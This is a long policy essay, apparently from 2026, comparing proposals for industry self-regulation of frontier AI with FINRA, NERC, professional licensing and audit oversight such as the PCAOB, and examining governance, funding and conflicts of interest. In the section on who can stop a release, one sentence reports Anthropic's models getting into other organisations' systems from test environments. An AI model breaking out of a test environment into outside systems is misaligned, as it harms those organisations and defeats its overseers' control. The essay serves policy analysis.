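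FINRA has faced a similar challenge from Alpine Securities, a brokerage firm in Salt Lake City that it tried to expel through a fast procedure. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024) the federal appeals court in Washington held that FINRA probably couldn't expel the firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. Expulsion would have closed the business at once, so a later appeal might have come too late. The ruling was preliminary and did not change FINRA's other powers. In June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal.

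An AI body would therefore be safest legally if its supervisor could rewrite its rules and approved the heaviest penalties before they took effect. NERC's rules look more open to legal challenge than FINRA's because FERC can't edit NERC's standards, although they don't bind anyone until FERC approves them.

The second point creates a practical problem. Taking a model off the market could harm its developer as much as expulsion harms a brokerage firm. But if someone is using the model to attack a hospital's computers, a long review could let the attack continue. A statute could avoid the problem by letting the agency issue the emergency order itself, on the private body's advice. The agency would then need somebody on duty who understood the evidence.

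### Google's FARO and Hassabis's standards body

The idea of copying these bodies for AI predates the 2026 proposals. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) named FINRA and NERC as models. In an article for CEPA, a think tank, Christopher Covino preferred NERC, partly because he thought Republicans and the industry would never accept direct regulation.

Google backed the idea in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (June 2026), calling its version a "frontier AI regulatory organization" (FARO). A developer would become a member once it had built a frontier model. Google would start with a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations in training, then replace it with a measure of what models can do. Independent directors and industry representatives would share the board, but Google didn't say which group should have the majority. It suggested the Commerce,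 Treasury or Energy Department as a possible supervisor.

In the early years, professional audit firms would check once a year whether each developer had followed its own safety framework. The developer could respond to the findings and plan corrections before the auditors finished their report. The auditors would then send the report to the FARO in confidence. Once the FARO had adopted technical standards, auditors would check models against those.

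Google has good reasons to keep unfixed security flaws secret. But with confidential reports, outsiders couldn't tell whether a developer had passed easily or barely. The early audits would also share the weakness of the chemical industry's certificates, since a company could fully comply with a lax framework. It is also unclear how much Google wants to make compulsory. The white paper describes existing bodies that enforce binding rules, but the announcement, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026), refers to "independent, voluntary audits".

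In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July, Hassabis proposed a body that would test the models themselves. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review "up to 30 days before release". Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body would first write tests with the developers' help and later create secret ones, so that developers couldn't train their models to pass. Its board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community.

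The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that handed over its model the day before release would still comply with the wording. Hassabis also thought the body could coordinate a slowdown if the danger became serious enough. Agreements of that kind create the greatest antitrust risk, so the body would need clear authority from Congress first.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a stronger role for government than Hassabis's plan gave it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared Amodei's plan to the Federal Aviation Administration because it would let a government agency block releases from the start. Under Hassabis's plan, nobody could block a release during the voluntary period.

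Some critics thought even a well-run FARO would be too narrow. An article in Tech Policy Press argued that Google was helping to define what counts as an AI problem. The FARO would handle dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, while existing laws, with some amendments, would cover most of the harms people encounter in everyday products. A specialised body can still be useful if other agencies deal with the harms it doesn't cover, but Congress would have to make sure they did.

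### What became of the plan Bessent helped develop

Bessent's involvement followed a confused few weeks in June 2026. The government had imposed export controls that led Anthropic to temporarily disable two models, and OpenAI had changed another model at the government's request. Both companies complained that officials were overreacting. In July the Bloomberg reporters Eastland and Cook revealed a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, as FINRA does. Bessent had helped develop it, and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it. The plan didn't settle who would pay for the regulator, which tests it would run or what exactly the SEC would do.

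The SEC was an odd choice in some respects. It knows more than any other agency about supervising private regulators, but it has no expertise in biological weapons or cyberattacks. OpenAI and Anthropic were also still private companies, although both were considering going public.

Officials then circulated a draft executive order for an AI self-regulatory organisation, but it stalled, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. In mid-August President Trump called Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. According to The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026), Zuckerberg wanted the regulator's leaders to share Trump's light-touch approach, but didn't ask Trump to scrap the regulator. By early September the White House was choosing between a FINRA-style body and a voluntary ratings scheme like the film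 industry's, according to *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026).

Jensen Huang of Nvidia also raised objections with Trump, as did Elon Musk, who had praised Hassabis's proposal in July. The three executives worried about who would run the body and whether it would concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* reported in September that Trump did not agree to set it up. He said publicly that the only AI regulation the country needed was a "strong and smart president".

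The White House Accord followed on 29 September, without a regulator or supervising agency. The administration has since turned to existing law. The FTC has opened an investigation into possible unfair or deceptive practices at several AI companies, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The investigation may lead to penalties for a company that misled its customers, but it doesn't make anyone responsible for approving a joint safety rule.

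The executives' worry about concentrated power was reasonable, and it applies to any body whose leading members write rules for their competitors. A supervisor who can change those rules is one way to address it. By stopping the supervised version, the critics left OpenAI, Anthropic and Google free to plan one without a supervisor.

### Thomas's design

Mark Thomas, a Harvard law graduate, proposed a FINRA for AI in April 2026, before Google did. He had changed his mind on several points by his second article, in July, which contains the most detailed of these plans.

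In April he gave every member company a seat on the board. By July he wanted the members to elect a smaller number of industry governors, so that no company was guaranteed a seat it could use to push for rules that hurt its rivals. Independent governors would outnumber the industry governors by two or three. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. With those numbers, the industry would win a vote if two public governors sided with it, so the quality of the independent governors matters as much as their number.

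Thomas proposes that a committee with an independent majority nominate the independent governors. A candidate would need support from a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independent governors, and the supervising agency could veto the choice. He expects this to produce people both sides respect, and he would prefer shrewd, combative overseers to famous scientists.

A drawback of the double vote is that the companies could reject any candidate who seemed likely to be strict. Suppose the independent governors outnumber the industry governors by two, and three independent governors reach the end of their terms. The industry governors could then gain a majority by rejecting every replacement. Thomas doesn't say what would happen then. Congress could fix this by letting governors stay until someone replaces them, or by letting the agency fill a seat that stays empty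 too long.

His funding plan also changed. In April he proposed that developers pay fees. In July he proposed a charge on companies that provide computing power, which would pass the cost on to their users. If providers sold $200 billion of computing a year, a 0.1% charge would raise $200 million. Thomas puts the cost of a good AI engineer at about $1 million a year, so the body could hire 100 of them and have $100 million left for testing and other expenses. Congress would set upper and lower limits on the charge.

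No single developer could then threaten to withhold its fee. But Google and some other AI companies also sell computing power, so much of the money would still come from companies with an interest in the rules.

Thomas would give the supervisor more power over rules than either FERC or the SEC has alone. The supervisor could ask the body for a rule on a particular subject by a legal deadline, and impose its own if the response was inadequate. To stop a hostile supervisor from taking over, Congress would limit the subjects on which the supervisor could edit rules and require it to give reasons, and the courts would settle disputes.

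The body's staff would examine how developers choose data, train models and monitor them after release. They would also test models that a company uses only internally. The body could order extra tests or closer monitoring, while the supervisor would focus on imposing large fines and suspending models already in use. In April, Thomas had proposed letting the private body suspend models itself. The later version fits better with the *Alpine* ruling.

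Most of this would need a new law. In the meantime, Thomas suggests that the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary body, and that CAISI, the government's AI testing office, could approve the body's guidelines. Federal agencies could then limit their AI purchases to companies that followed those guidelines. That would give developers a strong reason to join, but a company that didn't need government contracts could still refuse.

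### The same body with and without a supervisor

For decades the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) was an industry association whose standards were voluntary. On 14 August 2003 a blackout cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. American and Canadian investigators found that companies had violated NERC's standards, which NERC had no power to enforce. They recommended that governments make the standards compulsory, and in 2005 Congress did so and put the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission in charge.

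The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would be in the position NERC was in before 2005. A developer could decline to join or leave after an unfavourable decision. An excluded competitor would have no agency to appeal to, and members would have no special protection from antitrust suits. The members might still publish excellent standards, and they could start without waiting for Congress.

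Supporters of industry self-regulation see the lack of a supervisor as an advantage. City Journal's *A Roadmap for Sensible AI Regulation* argued that nobody in government can or should try to work out how to regulate AI, so the companies should do it together. It cited the law professor Aram Gavoor, who found that effective self-regulation makes outside regulation less likely. This gives an industry a reason to regulate itself well, but only while politicians seem ready to step in. It also gives the industry a reason to look effective, which is easier. According to 李, a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and politicians sometimes respond to public worry by setting up a new organisation.

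### How well the supervised bodies have done

Writing for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, Steele (2026) concludes in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* that a self-regulatory organization (SRO) could be one part of AI regulation but never all of it. He worries that the wrong system would lock in a few established companies at the public's expense. The history of American finance gives his conclusion some support.

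FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, oversaw the dealers on the Nasdaq stock market, where share prices then moved in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 two finance professors, William Christie and Paul Schultz, showed that dealers in 70 of 100 heavily traded shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths, such as $20⅛ or $20⅜. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. Neither the association nor the SEC had stopped the practice. The SEC later censured the association for failing to police its members and, as Thomas notes, made it give the public more seats on its board.

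The failure over Allen Stanford's $7 billion fraud was worse. A committee that FINRA set up in 2009 found that the organisation had received credible warnings from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005. The SEC's inspector general found that SEC examiners had suspected fraud since 1997. Having two regulators didn't help, because neither acted in time.

*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, by Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru (2019), also examines ordinary misconduct, using the records that FINRA publishes on everyone who worked as a financial adviser between 2005 and 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and they were five times as likely to commit further misconduct as the average adviser was to commit any. Around half lost their jobs after an offence, but 44% of those found another in the industry within a year. FINRA's penalties evidently left many repeat offenders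 in business. The study was possible only because FINRA makes these records public, and it can't show whether a government agency would have been stricter.

FERC failed to use its power over NERC after a cold spell caused blackouts in Texas in 2011. Staff at both organizations recommended that power companies protect their plants against freezing, and NERC published voluntary guidance. FERC could have ordered NERC to write a binding standard but didn't. In February 2021, another freeze left more than 4.5 million Texas homes and businesses without power, and the state counted 246 deaths from the storm. FERC approved mandatory cold-weather standards that August.

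Thomas argues that an AI body would be easier to supervise than FINRA because it would have perhaps a dozen members instead of thousands. A fraudster would find it hard to hide among so few companies. But each would be rich and well connected, and the events of August 2026 showed how easily their chief executives can reach the president. Thomas also thinks compliance costs would hardly deter new competitors, since training a frontier model already costs billions of dollars. This argument is less convincing for a company that can build a capable model cheaply by adapting one that somebody else has released.

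### Conditions for a trustworthy body

In July, the former government officials and policy experts Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy accepted the FINRA model but thought its success depended on details that nobody had settled. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, their first priority was to separate three functions. One organisation would define what "safe" and "tested" mean, another would build shared testing tools, and a third would evaluate the models. AI companies could pay for the tools, but their money should not influence the definitions.

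Thomas's body would write and enforce the rules from a single budget. Companies have less influence through a mandatory charge than through a fee they can withhold, so his plan partly serves the same goal. Nguyen and colleagues would probably still object, because the body that defined safety would depend on the industry's growth for its income.

They also want guaranteed access to the models. Developers currently decide for each release what outsiders may see, usually under a confidentiality agreement. Compulsory membership would guarantee access, but a body with early access to every frontier model would be a major target for foreign spies. FINRA has never had to protect anything comparable. An AI body would need staff with security clearances, and if much of its work became secret, the public would have to trust its conclusions without being able to check them.

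An independent body would still find models hard to assess, because a model can change after it passes a test and there is no settled science for deciding which results are good enough. The EU and the British, South Korean and Japanese governments might also hesitate to accept the judgement of an American body that American companies fund.

In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) would rather have Congress create a new expert agency. They argue that rules for a few frontier companies may be necessary but would not address the market power and surveillance that those companies build on. The agency they propose would enforce safety testing and deal with competition and personal data.

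Thomas concedes that Congress could give such an agency most of the advantages of an SRO, but doubts that it would, because it doesn't let civil servants earn $1 million a year. Some direct regulators already have some of these advantages. The agency that supervises national banks, for example, is funded by fees from those banks and pays more than the ordinary civil service, though far less than $1 million. The choice between an agency and an SRO therefore depends partly on how many top engineers a reviewer needs. Writing the tests may take dozens, but an agency that only judges them could manage with fewer.

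### When the president controls the supervisor

Congress designed the SEC, FERC and the FTC to be partly independent of the president, who could dismiss their members only for a good reason. In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the FTC, because her service didn't fit his administration's priorities. She sued, and the case reached the Supreme Court as *Trump v. Slaughter*. According to Thomas, the Court's decision lets the president remove the leaders of independent agencies at will.

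An AI body's independence therefore no longer depends much on whether it reports to the SEC or to the Commerce Department, so Thomas would choose a supervisor for its expertise and build it around CAISI. The new agency that Ramzanali and Lenhart want would have the same problem. Even if its officials owned no shares in AI companies, they could lose their jobs for being too strict with a company the president liked.

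Thomas's solution is to make the private body itself independent. Its governors would serve staggered terms longer than four years, and only the board could remove them. Some governors who took office under one president would therefore still be serving under the next.

The private nondelegation doctrine would limit that protection. Courts allow a private body to make binding rules only if the government has the final say, and the president now controls the officials who have it. The board's independence would provide less protection if courts required the agency to have more power over the rules.

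Opponents could also challenge the board's own status. *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010) concerned a board that oversees auditors and whose members the SEC appoints. Both sides agreed that the auditing board was part of the government for constitutional purposes, and the Supreme Court struck down its members' strong protection from dismissal. Governors elected by a private body are less vulnerable to such a challenge. But Thomas would have Congress name the first independent governors, or let a committee that includes the supervisor choose them, and an opponent could argue that this makes them government officials too.

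Congress could still make political interference harder by requiring the supervisor to publish its reasons for changing a safety rule. A developer, or a member of the public with a sufficient stake, could then ask a court to overturn a change that ignored the evidence. But courts are much less willing to force an agency to act, so a president who wanted weak rules might be able to keep existing ones by appointing a supervisor who never asked for better ones.

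## What the professions teach

FINRA and NERC mostly govern companies, while medicine, law and accountancy govern individuals, who have judged one another's work for generations. Two American lawyers have suggested organising AI engineers in a similar way. The older professions have a mixed record, and several have lost the right to review themselves.

### What makes an occupation a profession

In a profession, individuals need a licence to practise and owe a duty to the public as well as to whoever pays them. Fellow practitioners can discipline them, and the heaviest penalty is usually the loss of the licence. A doctor who moves to another hospital keeps the same licence and the same duties. In an industry such as chemicals, the members of a trade association are companies. The association can expel a company, but the company's employees have no duties to the association.

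*AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Sharma, 2025) proposes turning AI engineering into a profession. Congress would create a federal board of engineers and lay members to license anyone who builds commercial AI products. An engineer who ignored the profession's standards could lose the licence or face a malpractice suit.

Sharma expects a licence to protect engineers from their employers too. A hospital can't order a doctor to see twice as many patients if that would amount to malpractice. Similarly, if the profession decided that releasing very capable open models was against the public interest, Meta couldn't make its engineers release one.

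Licensing also keeps people out of professions, sometimes for no good reason. Sharma acknowledges that American cosmetologists need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. Discipline is often weak too, because state medical boards lack the staff and money to watch doctors closely. As remedies, Sharma proposes a well-funded board and a separate agency, such as the FTC, to enforce the standards, so even this proposal doesn't leave engineers to police themselves.

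### An ethical rule against building unsafe AI

Cullen O'Keefe (2021), in *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, started from a narrower problem. If AI developers agree not to make a certain product, a court may condemn the agreement under the per se rule. O'Keefe suggested that a professional body could instead adopt an ethical rule forbidding its members to build unsafe AI. He left "unsafe" undefined. From the case law he drew three conditions that might earn such a rule a hearing under the rule of reason:

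1. A professional body adopts it.
2. It does not directly affect prices or the level of output.
3. It tries to correct a market failure, such as customers knowing much less than the professionals who serve them.

Engineers already have rules of this kind. The National Society of Professional Engineers, which in 1978 lost its fight to ban competitive bidding, tells its members to put public safety first. Its ethics board has advised that an engineer could not remove emergency exit lights from a building's specifications to save money, and that a computer engineer could not write a program that would understate the pollution from power generators. O'Keefe knew of no antitrust suit against safety rules like these.

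### The cases behind the conditions

The special treatment of professions goes back to a footnote in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldfarb v. Virginia State Bar* (1975). A couple buying a house in Fairfax County, Virginia, needed a lawyer to examine the title. The county bar association's fee schedule set a minimum of 1% of the property's value. The couple wrote to 36 lawyers, and none of the 19 who replied would charge less. The state bar had warned that a lawyer who habitually undercut the schedule would be presumed guilty of misconduct.

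The Court called this price fixing and refused to exempt the "learned professions" from the Sherman Act. But in footnote 17 it said that treating a profession exactly like any other business would be unrealistic, and that the public-service side of professional work might sometimes call for a different analysis. In a speech, the Department of Justice called this a "glimmer of hope" for professional restraints other than price fixing.

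*California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999) concerned a code that banned misleading advertisements by the association's roughly 19,000 members. The FTC found that in practice the association also blocked advertisements that called fees low or reasonable, offered across-the-board discounts or made any claim about quality. For example, it objected to the phrase "gentle dentistry in a caring environment".

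The FTC and an appeals court condemned these restrictions after a brief analysis. The U.S. Supreme Court voted five to four to send the case back for a closer look. Patients find it hard to judge a dentist's work, so a ban on claims that nobody can verify might plausibly help them choose. The majority did not find that the ban had helped anyone, and Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, saw almost no sign that the association had tried to separate true claims from false ones. The appeals court later ordered the FTC to drop the case. The Federalist Society's *Narrow Victory for Dentists in Supreme Court Has Limited Significance* notes that the majority still accepted much of the FTC's view of how flexible the rule of reason should be.

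O'Keefe's closest analogy is *Wilk v. American Medical Association*. The association's code told doctors to practise scientific medicine and not to associate professionally with anyone who didn't, a group the association took to include chiropractors. Chiropractors sued, alleging a conspiracy to eliminate their profession. In 1983 a federal appeals court ordered a new trial and held that the per se rule did not apply, because the association's concern for scientific medicine raised questions too delicate for that rule.

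O'Keefe's paper discusses only that ruling, but the medical association later lost. At the second trial, the judge accepted that its concern was genuine, but the association failed to show that the concern had been reasonable throughout the boycott or that it could not have educated the public instead. The Seventh Circuit upheld the judgment in *Wilk v. American Medical Association* (1990). An ethical rule can therefore meet O'Keefe's three conditions and still be illegal.

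### Testing the argument on AI engineers

It is doubtful whether AI engineers count as a profession. O'Keefe relies on the Supreme Court's description of engineering as a learned profession. Sharma cites decisions in which judges refused to hold programmers to a professional standard of care, because no state licensed them and no governing body could enforce a code of ethics. Those were not antitrust cases, and an antitrust court might care more about how a professional body behaved than about licences. But people can build AI without joining any such body, so for now the rule would bind only those who chose to join. If the AI companies founded the body and told their staff to join, a court might treat the rule as an agreement between the companies.

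On output, O'Keefe argues that the rule only stops engineers from making a defective product. In his view, antitrust law is concerned with producers who sell less of something to raise its price, which is different from refusing to make it at all. The surgeons' case he cites, *Koefoot v. American College of Surgeons*, gives him some support. Several Nebraska doctors and community hospitals sued over the College's restrictions on "itinerant surgery", in which a surgeon operates and leaves the patient's care to someone not fully qualified. Judge Rovner (1987) thought the rule of reason was the right test for ethical rules of this type, although this one withheld a service from some patients.

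*California Dental* gives less support to an ethical rule about which models engineers may build. The Court said the relevant output was dental services, which the advertising restrictions affected only indirectly, but this rule would restrict AI services directly. Much would depend on the wording. A rule against releasing any model that fails a certain test resembles a product standard, while a rule against training anything larger than today's models looks like a limit on output, whoever adopts it.

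The benefit must also go to customers. O'Keefe is clear that danger to outsiders, however serious, doesn't count as the market failure. Suppose a model sometimes gives dangerous medical advice. Its users may be hurt and can't easily tell in advance, so the rule protects customers from a bad product. Now suppose the model works well for almost everyone but would help one user in a million make a biological weapon. Most of the people the rule protects may never have used the model, and its ordinary customers lose something they wanted. The *Wilk* courts drew a similar line by considering doctors' concern for patients but not a general wish to serve the public interest.

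Even when the aim is to protect customers, a ban may go further than necessary. If customers lack information, engineers could publish the test results and let them decide. In 1986 the Supreme Court rejected Indiana dentists' defence of their refusal to send X-rays to insurers, partly because the defence relied on the assumption that informed buyers would choose badly.

O'Keefe says only that there is a "colorable argument", meaning a plausible one, for judging the agreement under the rule of reason instead of the per se rule. He does not argue that his proposal would clearly win in court, that the agreement would be legal or that it would survive the rule of reason.

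### How accountants reviewed each other

A lawful professional rule still needs somebody to check that members follow it. American accountants ran a formal system of such checks for a quarter of a century. They had state licences, detailed standards and an old professional body, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), all of which AI engineers lack.

From 1977 the AICPA ran a programme under which firms that audited public companies had another accounting firm review their work every three years. The reviewers examined the firm's quality controls and a sample of its audits. Each firm chose its own reviewer. The largest firms reviewed one another, and none of them ever failed.

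The programme was supervised by a Public Oversight Board whose members came largely from outside the profession but whose funding came from within it. In 2000 the SEC asked the board to review whether firms were obeying the rules against owning shares in companies they audited. The board's funder, a section of the AICPA, told it that it would not pay for those reviews.

The peer review system did produce some useful information. In *The Credibility of Self-Regulation* (2005), Gilles Hilary and Clive Lennox found that audit firms gained clients after clean reviews and lost them after bad ones. Reviewers were evidently willing to criticise smaller firms. The programme was weakest among the few very large firms that audited most of the largest companies.

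Enron, an energy company, filed for bankruptcy in December 2001 after admitting that it had overstated its profits by more than $500 million. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for non-audit work. Andersen staff had shredded Enron documents. Within weeks of the bankruptcy, Andersen announced that it had passed its latest peer review, by its competitor Deloitte & Touche. The Public Oversight Board voted to disband in January 2002. In June another Andersen client, WorldCom, disclosed that it had misreported $3.8 billion of expenses, and Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act the following month.

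### What replaced peer review

The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers the firms that audit public companies, sets auditing standards, inspects audits and disciplines offenders. The SEC appoints the board's members and approves its rules and budget. The board's money comes mainly from a compulsory fee on public companies and brokerage firms, so an audit firm that dislikes an inspection can't cut off the board's funding.

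Congress limited accountants' influence on the board without excluding their expertise. Exactly two of the five members must be, or have been, certified public accountants. If one of the two is the chair, that person must not have practised for at least five years before taking the post. Members work full time and may not share in an audit firm's profits, although they may draw a fixed pension from one.

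Inspectors visit the largest firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. They publish the faults they find in individual audits. Criticisms of a firm's quality controls stay secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

There is reasonably good evidence that this helped. In *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (2020), Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett compared companies that the new regime reached at different times. Investors reacted more strongly to a company's earnings news once its auditor came under the regime, which suggests that they trusted the figures more. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign companies listed in the United States whose auditors were in countries that let the board's inspectors in with those whose auditors were in countries that refused. Auditors open to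 inspection gave more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls.

Those comparisons are more informative than comparing audits before and after the act, because the act also stopped auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to their audit clients and made executives certify their companies' accounts. But they measure signs of better auditing and can't show how many frauds the inspections prevented.

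Other findings are less favorable. Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman, in *Auditing the Auditors* (2010), found that clients did not seem to use the board's reports to judge audit firms, and that the public learned less about a firm's quality controls than it had under peer review. The inspectors found that auditors had gathered too little evidence in 46% of the audits they examined in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The inspectors pick many audits because they look risky, so these rates don't represent all audits, but they are high for a system more than twenty years old.

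Inspection also gave firms a reason to cheat. KPMG hired people from the PCAOB and used them to get confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. Its staff then went back over their work on some of those audits. In 2019 KPMG paid the SEC $50 million to settle charges over this and over cheating in training exams.

### The PCAOB in 2026

The board has become less independent of politics than of accountants. Its strictness has changed with the SEC's leadership. Bloomberg Government's *Atkins Treads Familiar Path with Audit Board Leadership Overhaul* reports that enforcement penalties shrank under an earlier chairman, William Duhnke. They then reached record levels under Erica Williams. In 2025 the House passed a bill that would have abolished the board and moved its work to the SEC, but the Senate dropped the provision. Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members*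 (2026) reports that Williams resigned in July 2025 at the request of the SEC's new chairman, Paul Atkins.

In January 2026 the SEC cut the board's budget by 9.4%, to $362.1 million, and the chair's pay by 52%. Atkins described the fee that funds the board as a tax on companies, and the SEC (2026) presented the cuts as fiscal discipline. The new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, had spent forty years at Ernst & Young, one of the largest firms the board inspects. He retired in 2019, early enough to satisfy the five-year limit.

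Logothetis wants inspectors to use each firm's internal assessments to find risky clients, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). He said this could let them inspect more audits. It would also make them more dependent on what firms say about themselves. Mondaq's *SEC Chief Enforcement Accountant Confirms SEC To Staff New Enforcement Group* reports that the SEC is recruiting its own group to pursue failures by auditors. Enforcement overall therefore need not weaken even if the board's does.

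The board still has no formal definition of audit quality. Board member George Botic asked the public this year whether it should adopt one, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting* (2026). Auditing is therefore a precedent for starting AI safety reviews before experts agree on what the reviews measure, although auditors do have detailed standards for how to carry out an audit.

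### Overseers of the overseers in Britain

Britain kept its professional regulators and put other bodies above them. In England and Wales, the Law Society used to both represent solicitors and handle complaints against them, often slowly. A government-commissioned review by David Clementi recommended separating the two jobs, and the Legal Services Act 2007 did so. The act also created the Legal Services Board, which has a lay chair and a lay majority. The board approves changes to the rules of the bodies that regulate lawyers, and it can give those bodies directions and fine them. Lawyers ultimately pay for the board through a levy.

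After the collapse of Axiom Ince, a law firm from which more than £60 million of clients' money had disappeared, the Legal Services Board commissioned an independent review. The review concluded in 2024 that the Solicitors Regulation Authority had not acted adequately or effectively. It gave the public a frank account of the regulator's failure, but only after clients had lost their money.

Health care followed a similar path. An inquiry into the deaths of children after heart surgery in Bristol led Parliament to create an overseer in 2002, now called the Professional Standards Authority. It reviews the performance of ten regulators, including those for doctors and nurses. If a disciplinary panel is too lenient with a dangerous practitioner, the Authority can take the case to court. Practitioners have no reason to appeal against a lenient penalty, so somebody else needs the right to do it.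 The doctors' regulator, the General Medical Council, gained a similar right in 2015. The SEC, by contrast, can't increase a FINRA penalty that is too light.

Neither British overseer does the regulators' daily work, so each can be fairly small. But the overseers also add a layer of administration, and the public may find it hard to tell who is responsible when something goes wrong.

### Who can stop a release

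An AI engineer's refusal is less likely to stop the work than a surgeon's. An operation can't go ahead until some surgeon agrees to perform it. Many people contribute to a frontier model, and the company can reassign the work of any one of them. The company also controls the computers and decides when to start training and when to release the model.

A law could give one person's refusal more force. In 1981 a walkway at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City collapsed and killed 114 people. The American Society of Civil Engineers' conduct committee held that the engineer whose seal approved the final design was responsible for all of it, including parts that others had worked on. Sharma wants the person who gives an AI product final approval to bear the same responsibility. That person might be someone like the licensed safety officers in Mark Thomas's design. If the law barred any release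 without that person's signature, a company could not simply work around an objection.

But the company would still choose and pay the person who signs. Enron's auditors at Arthur Andersen held licences and owed a duty to the public. Carl Bass, a partner in the Andersen group that advised on difficult accounting questions, objected to some of Enron's accounting. Enron complained, and in March 2001 Andersen removed him from its work for Enron.

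A duty to report may be more useful than a right to refuse. Under the engineers' code, members whose judgement is overruled in a way that endangers life must notify their employer or client and any other appropriate authority. A similar duty for AI engineers would give an outside reviewer information that the company might not volunteer. The law would have to protect engineers who had signed confidentiality agreements.

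Sharma's licence would also start too late to address some of the main risks. It would cover commercial products but not research laboratories, because Sharma reasons that a physician who studies new treatments in a laboratory is not practising medicine. But a frontier model can do damage before it becomes a product, as when Anthropic's models got into other organisations' systems from test environments.

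Inspecting auditors is easier to adapt to AI than licensing engineers, because it already deals with firms. Under the White House Accord, developers will choose their own auditors, as public companies do, but no equivalent of the PCAOB will re-examine a sample of those audits. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would certify auditors to review the companies that founded it. It would be more like the accountants' old Public Oversight Board than the PCAOB, which replaced that board.

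## What it means to have no financial stake

A reviewer can be paid for its work without having a financial stake in the result, though it is sometimes hard to tell whether a payment creates one. Enron paid Arthur Andersen for its audits, so Andersen could lose a client by reporting bad news. The inspectors who now check such audits are paid from a compulsory fee, so they don't face that risk.

One test for a financial stake is whether the reviewer, or the body it works for, could expect to be richer after a favourable report on a model than after a damning one, or the reverse. A reviewer that profits when a model fails therefore has a stake too.

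### Ways to gain from a result

Owning shares is the simplest kind of financial stake. A reviewer with $200,000 of a developer's shares loses $20,000 if a damning report cuts the share price by a tenth.

Fees are harder to classify. A fee that the developer pays only if its model passes is plainly a stake. A flat fee, owed whatever the reviewer concludes, isn't a stake by itself, but if the developer chooses its reviewer each year, the reviewer has future fees to protect. An auditor that charges $500,000 a year and expects a satisfied developer to rehire it for five more years has $2.5 million at risk, even though this year's fee is safe.

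Reviewers may also hope for a job with the company they are reviewing. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), by Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia, studied credit analysts who left rating agencies to work for companies they had rated. Before they moved, these analysts rated their future employers more generously than other agencies did, but they did not favor the other companies they rated. However, *The Job Rating Game* (2020), by Elisabeth Kempf, found that investment banks tended to hire the more accurate analysts. The hope of a job can therefore encourage good work, but it risks biasing reviewers when they are assessing a company that might hire them.

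A reviewer can depend on a developer for other things, such as a grant or early access to models. A reviewer that loses its access after a critical report may soon have nothing to test and little to show its donors. Competitors have the opposite interest, because they can win the customers who abandon a model that fails review.

Political, career and ideological interests, such as a campaign group's wish for stricter laws, need different remedies from financial ones, because people can't remove them by selling shares. The two kinds sometimes overlap, as when an official who expects to be dismissed after a strict report faces political pressure and the loss of a salary. Protecting the official from dismissal deals with both.

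### Judges, officials and auditors

Some of the strictest American rules on financial stakes apply to judges. In the 1920s Ohio let village mayors try people for Prohibition offences committed anywhere in their county, without a jury. The village of North College Hill had 1,104 residents, but its county, which included Cincinnati, had more than half a million. Mayor Pugh kept the court costs on top of his salary, but only when he convicted the defendant. He convicted a man named Tumey of possessing liquor, fined him $100 and collected $12 in costs.

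In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed a conviction by a mayor who earned $12 from it. The Court held that a trial violates due process, the fair procedure that the Constitution guarantees, if the judge has "a direct, personal, substantial, pecuniary interest" in convicting the defendant. It accepted that some mayors would ignore the $12, but asked whether the arrangement offered "a possible temptation to the average man as a judge". The state pointed out that the evidence against Tumey was strong and that he had received the minimum fine, but the Court said he still had a right to an impartial judge.

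The U.S. Supreme Court also relied on the village's finances. North College Hill received half of the fines, and Pugh was responsible for its budget. He had told residents that he would keep the "Liquor Court" going if the village needed the money. In *Ward v. Monroeville* (1972), the Court applied the same reasoning to a mayor who received none of the money himself, because fines and fees supplied about half of his village's income in some years. But in *Dugan v. Ohio* (1928), it had allowed a mayor with a fixed salary and little control over his city's finances to judge cases.

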